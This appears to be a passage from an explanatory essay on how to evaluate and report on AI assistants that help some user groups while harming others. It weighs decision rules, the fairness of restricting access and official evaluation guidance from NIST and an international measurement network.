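If the third policy is impossible, a decision-maker who wants the best average outcome will give everyone the AI. Choosing the best average is the standard rule in decision theory, and its main drawback here is that it harms group B to benefit group A. It also requires a reliable estimate of group A's share of users, because the average effect is negative when that share is below 40%.

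Some researchers object that causing a loss is worse than withholding an equal gain. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, argue that "do no harm" makes it worse to kill a patient who would have lived without treatment than to fail to save one who would have died. In the example, the share helped exceeds the share harmed by 5 points. If each person harmed counts twice as much as each person helped, the value of giving everyone the AI is 5 minus the percentage harmed. From the totals alone, this value could be anywhere from +5 to −30. Under such uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues minimise the largest possible regret, which here means not giving everyone the AI. The group results make the choice easier because they show that at least 10% are harmed, so the value is −5 or lower.

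Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call decisions based on such unobservable outcomes "dangerously misguided". In the example, refusing the AI to everyone means that five fewer people in every 100 succeed. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe an alternative definition of harm, in which a doctor harms a patient by choosing a treatment with a worse expected outcome, given what is known about that patient. By this definition, giving the AI to group B is harmful and giving it to group A is not, even though it may leave some members of group A worse off. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment is harmful if they use the same information. That would remove one reason for preferring the counterfactual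 approach, but one would still have to decide how much weight to give a loss.

Both definitions also need a baseline for comparison. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) notes that harm is always relative to some existing or alternative policy. For example, once a company has given everyone an assistant, withdrawing it would harm the people it had been helping.

Another approach is to protect the worst-off group, either by maximising the lowest success rate or by forbidding losses to any group. In the table, AI for nobody and AI for everyone tie under the first rule, because the lowest rate is 50% either way, while the second rule excludes AI for everyone. The rules can also conflict. If AI raised one group from 30% to 40% and lowered another from 80% to 70%, only the first rule would support using it. Either rule lets a small group block a large benefit to others,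 and both are sensitive to noise, because the lowest of many estimated effects can be negative even when every group gains.

Using a separate policy for each group or setting does best in the table and satisfies every rule discussed so far, but it requires telling the groups apart. If the system misclassified 20% of each group, the average would fall from 75% to 70%. This would still be better than AI for everyone as long as the system misclassified less than 40% of each group. Even with perfect sorting, up to 25% of people could fail under the policy chosen for their group when they would have succeeded under the other.

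For dangerous capabilities, the relevant figure is the highest score over all plausible settings, because a person who wants to cause harm will choose the setting that works best. Averages across users can also mislead, because hindering some people doesn't make the people AI enables any less dangerous. In the laboratory trial with biology novices, 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without it. Taken at face value, these rates still allow that AI could have enabled up to 5.2% of the novices to succeed, if it also hindered slightly more of them. A drawback of using the highest score is that a lucky result may lead to unnecessary safeguards.

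### Restricting access by group

Basing access on group membership raises objections even when it produces the best outcomes. One is that it judges individuals by an average. In group B, up to 30% of people might succeed only with the AI, and a ban would deny them that chance. A better predictor of who benefits would reduce this problem, but a trial cannot check any predictor person by person.

Discrimination is a more serious concern if the groups are defined by race, sex or disability, or by something closely related to them. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations ask for tests of both disparate treatment, in which identical inputs produce different outputs for different protected classes, and disparate impact. Measuring effects by protected class is necessary to find such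 harms, but using protected class to decide who gets access would itself be differential treatment. The letter doesn't address that use.

In Kenya, offering the adviser only to stronger businesses would widen the gap between them and weaker ones. But offering it to everyone would widen the gap further, because the weaker businesses would also lose 10%. Concern about favouring people who are already ahead is therefore a better reason to improve the adviser than to give it to everyone.

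Excluding a group is also hard in practice because people can misreport their group or use another provider's model, and a novice who is excluded today may be an expert next year. An alternative is to publish the results and let people decide for themselves. This respects their choice, but it relies on them knowing whether they benefit. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

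Changing what the system does often avoids the dilemma. The mathematics tutor that gave hints instead of solutions kept the gain in practice scores with no detectable loss on the exam, and without excluding any student. Restricting a system by task is also easier to defend than restricting it by person. Few people would object if a company used one prompt for mathematics and another for reading. If neither option is available, a provider could turn the assistant off by default for the group that loses on average, explain why, and let its members turn it on.

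### What to report

A reader can apply any of these rules only if the report contains the necessary results. For the invented assistant, the report could state that, compared with no AI, the success rate rises by 30 points in group A (interval 24 to 36) and falls by 20 in group B (interval 14 to 26). It would add that the average of +5 assumes groups of equal size and becomes negative if group A makes up less than 40% of users. It would also give the result at each dose tested, such as reasoning budgets from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, and list untested conditions, such as other languages or use over several months.

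Official guidance covers part of this. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, advises organisations that test other companies' models:

| Content of the report | The Network's advice | What the advice leaves out |
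|---|---|---|
| Effects by condition, with intervals | Report uncertainty, and measure the components of an ability separately | Whether a change helps some groups and harms others |
| Range of doses | Report the reasoning effort, and record every setting tried and its results | Which range of settings to try |
| Assumed mix | Test under conditions that resemble real use | The shares of users or tasks behind an average |
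| Untested conditions | Acknowledge any aspects that the evaluation excludes | Whether an effect might reverse under them |

The Network tells evaluators that higher reasoning effort generally improves performance, though the benefit depends on the subject. This could encourage them to test only the highest setting. It recommends the mean for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. Its guidance excludes human uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't advise on what to do when a system helps some users and harms others. Its advice to keep full logs is still useful, because an evaluator who has every answer can later count how many answers flipped.

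The US guidance is spread across several documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers objectives, testing and reporting for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises another publication, which distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for the second are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. But the "similar" questions presumably come in the same proportions as those in the benchmark, so an organisation whose users ask a different mix still has to reweight the results. The publication also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which helps to distinguish real reversals from noise.

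NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 6 October, comes closest to addressing who benefits. It sets out a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals and the system's real-world effects. An organisation could use this method to design an assessment that includes losses in a particular group. In its letter on the January draft, NFHA asks for high-stakes evaluations to include results by protected class, and for the guidance to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds that a system causes harm.
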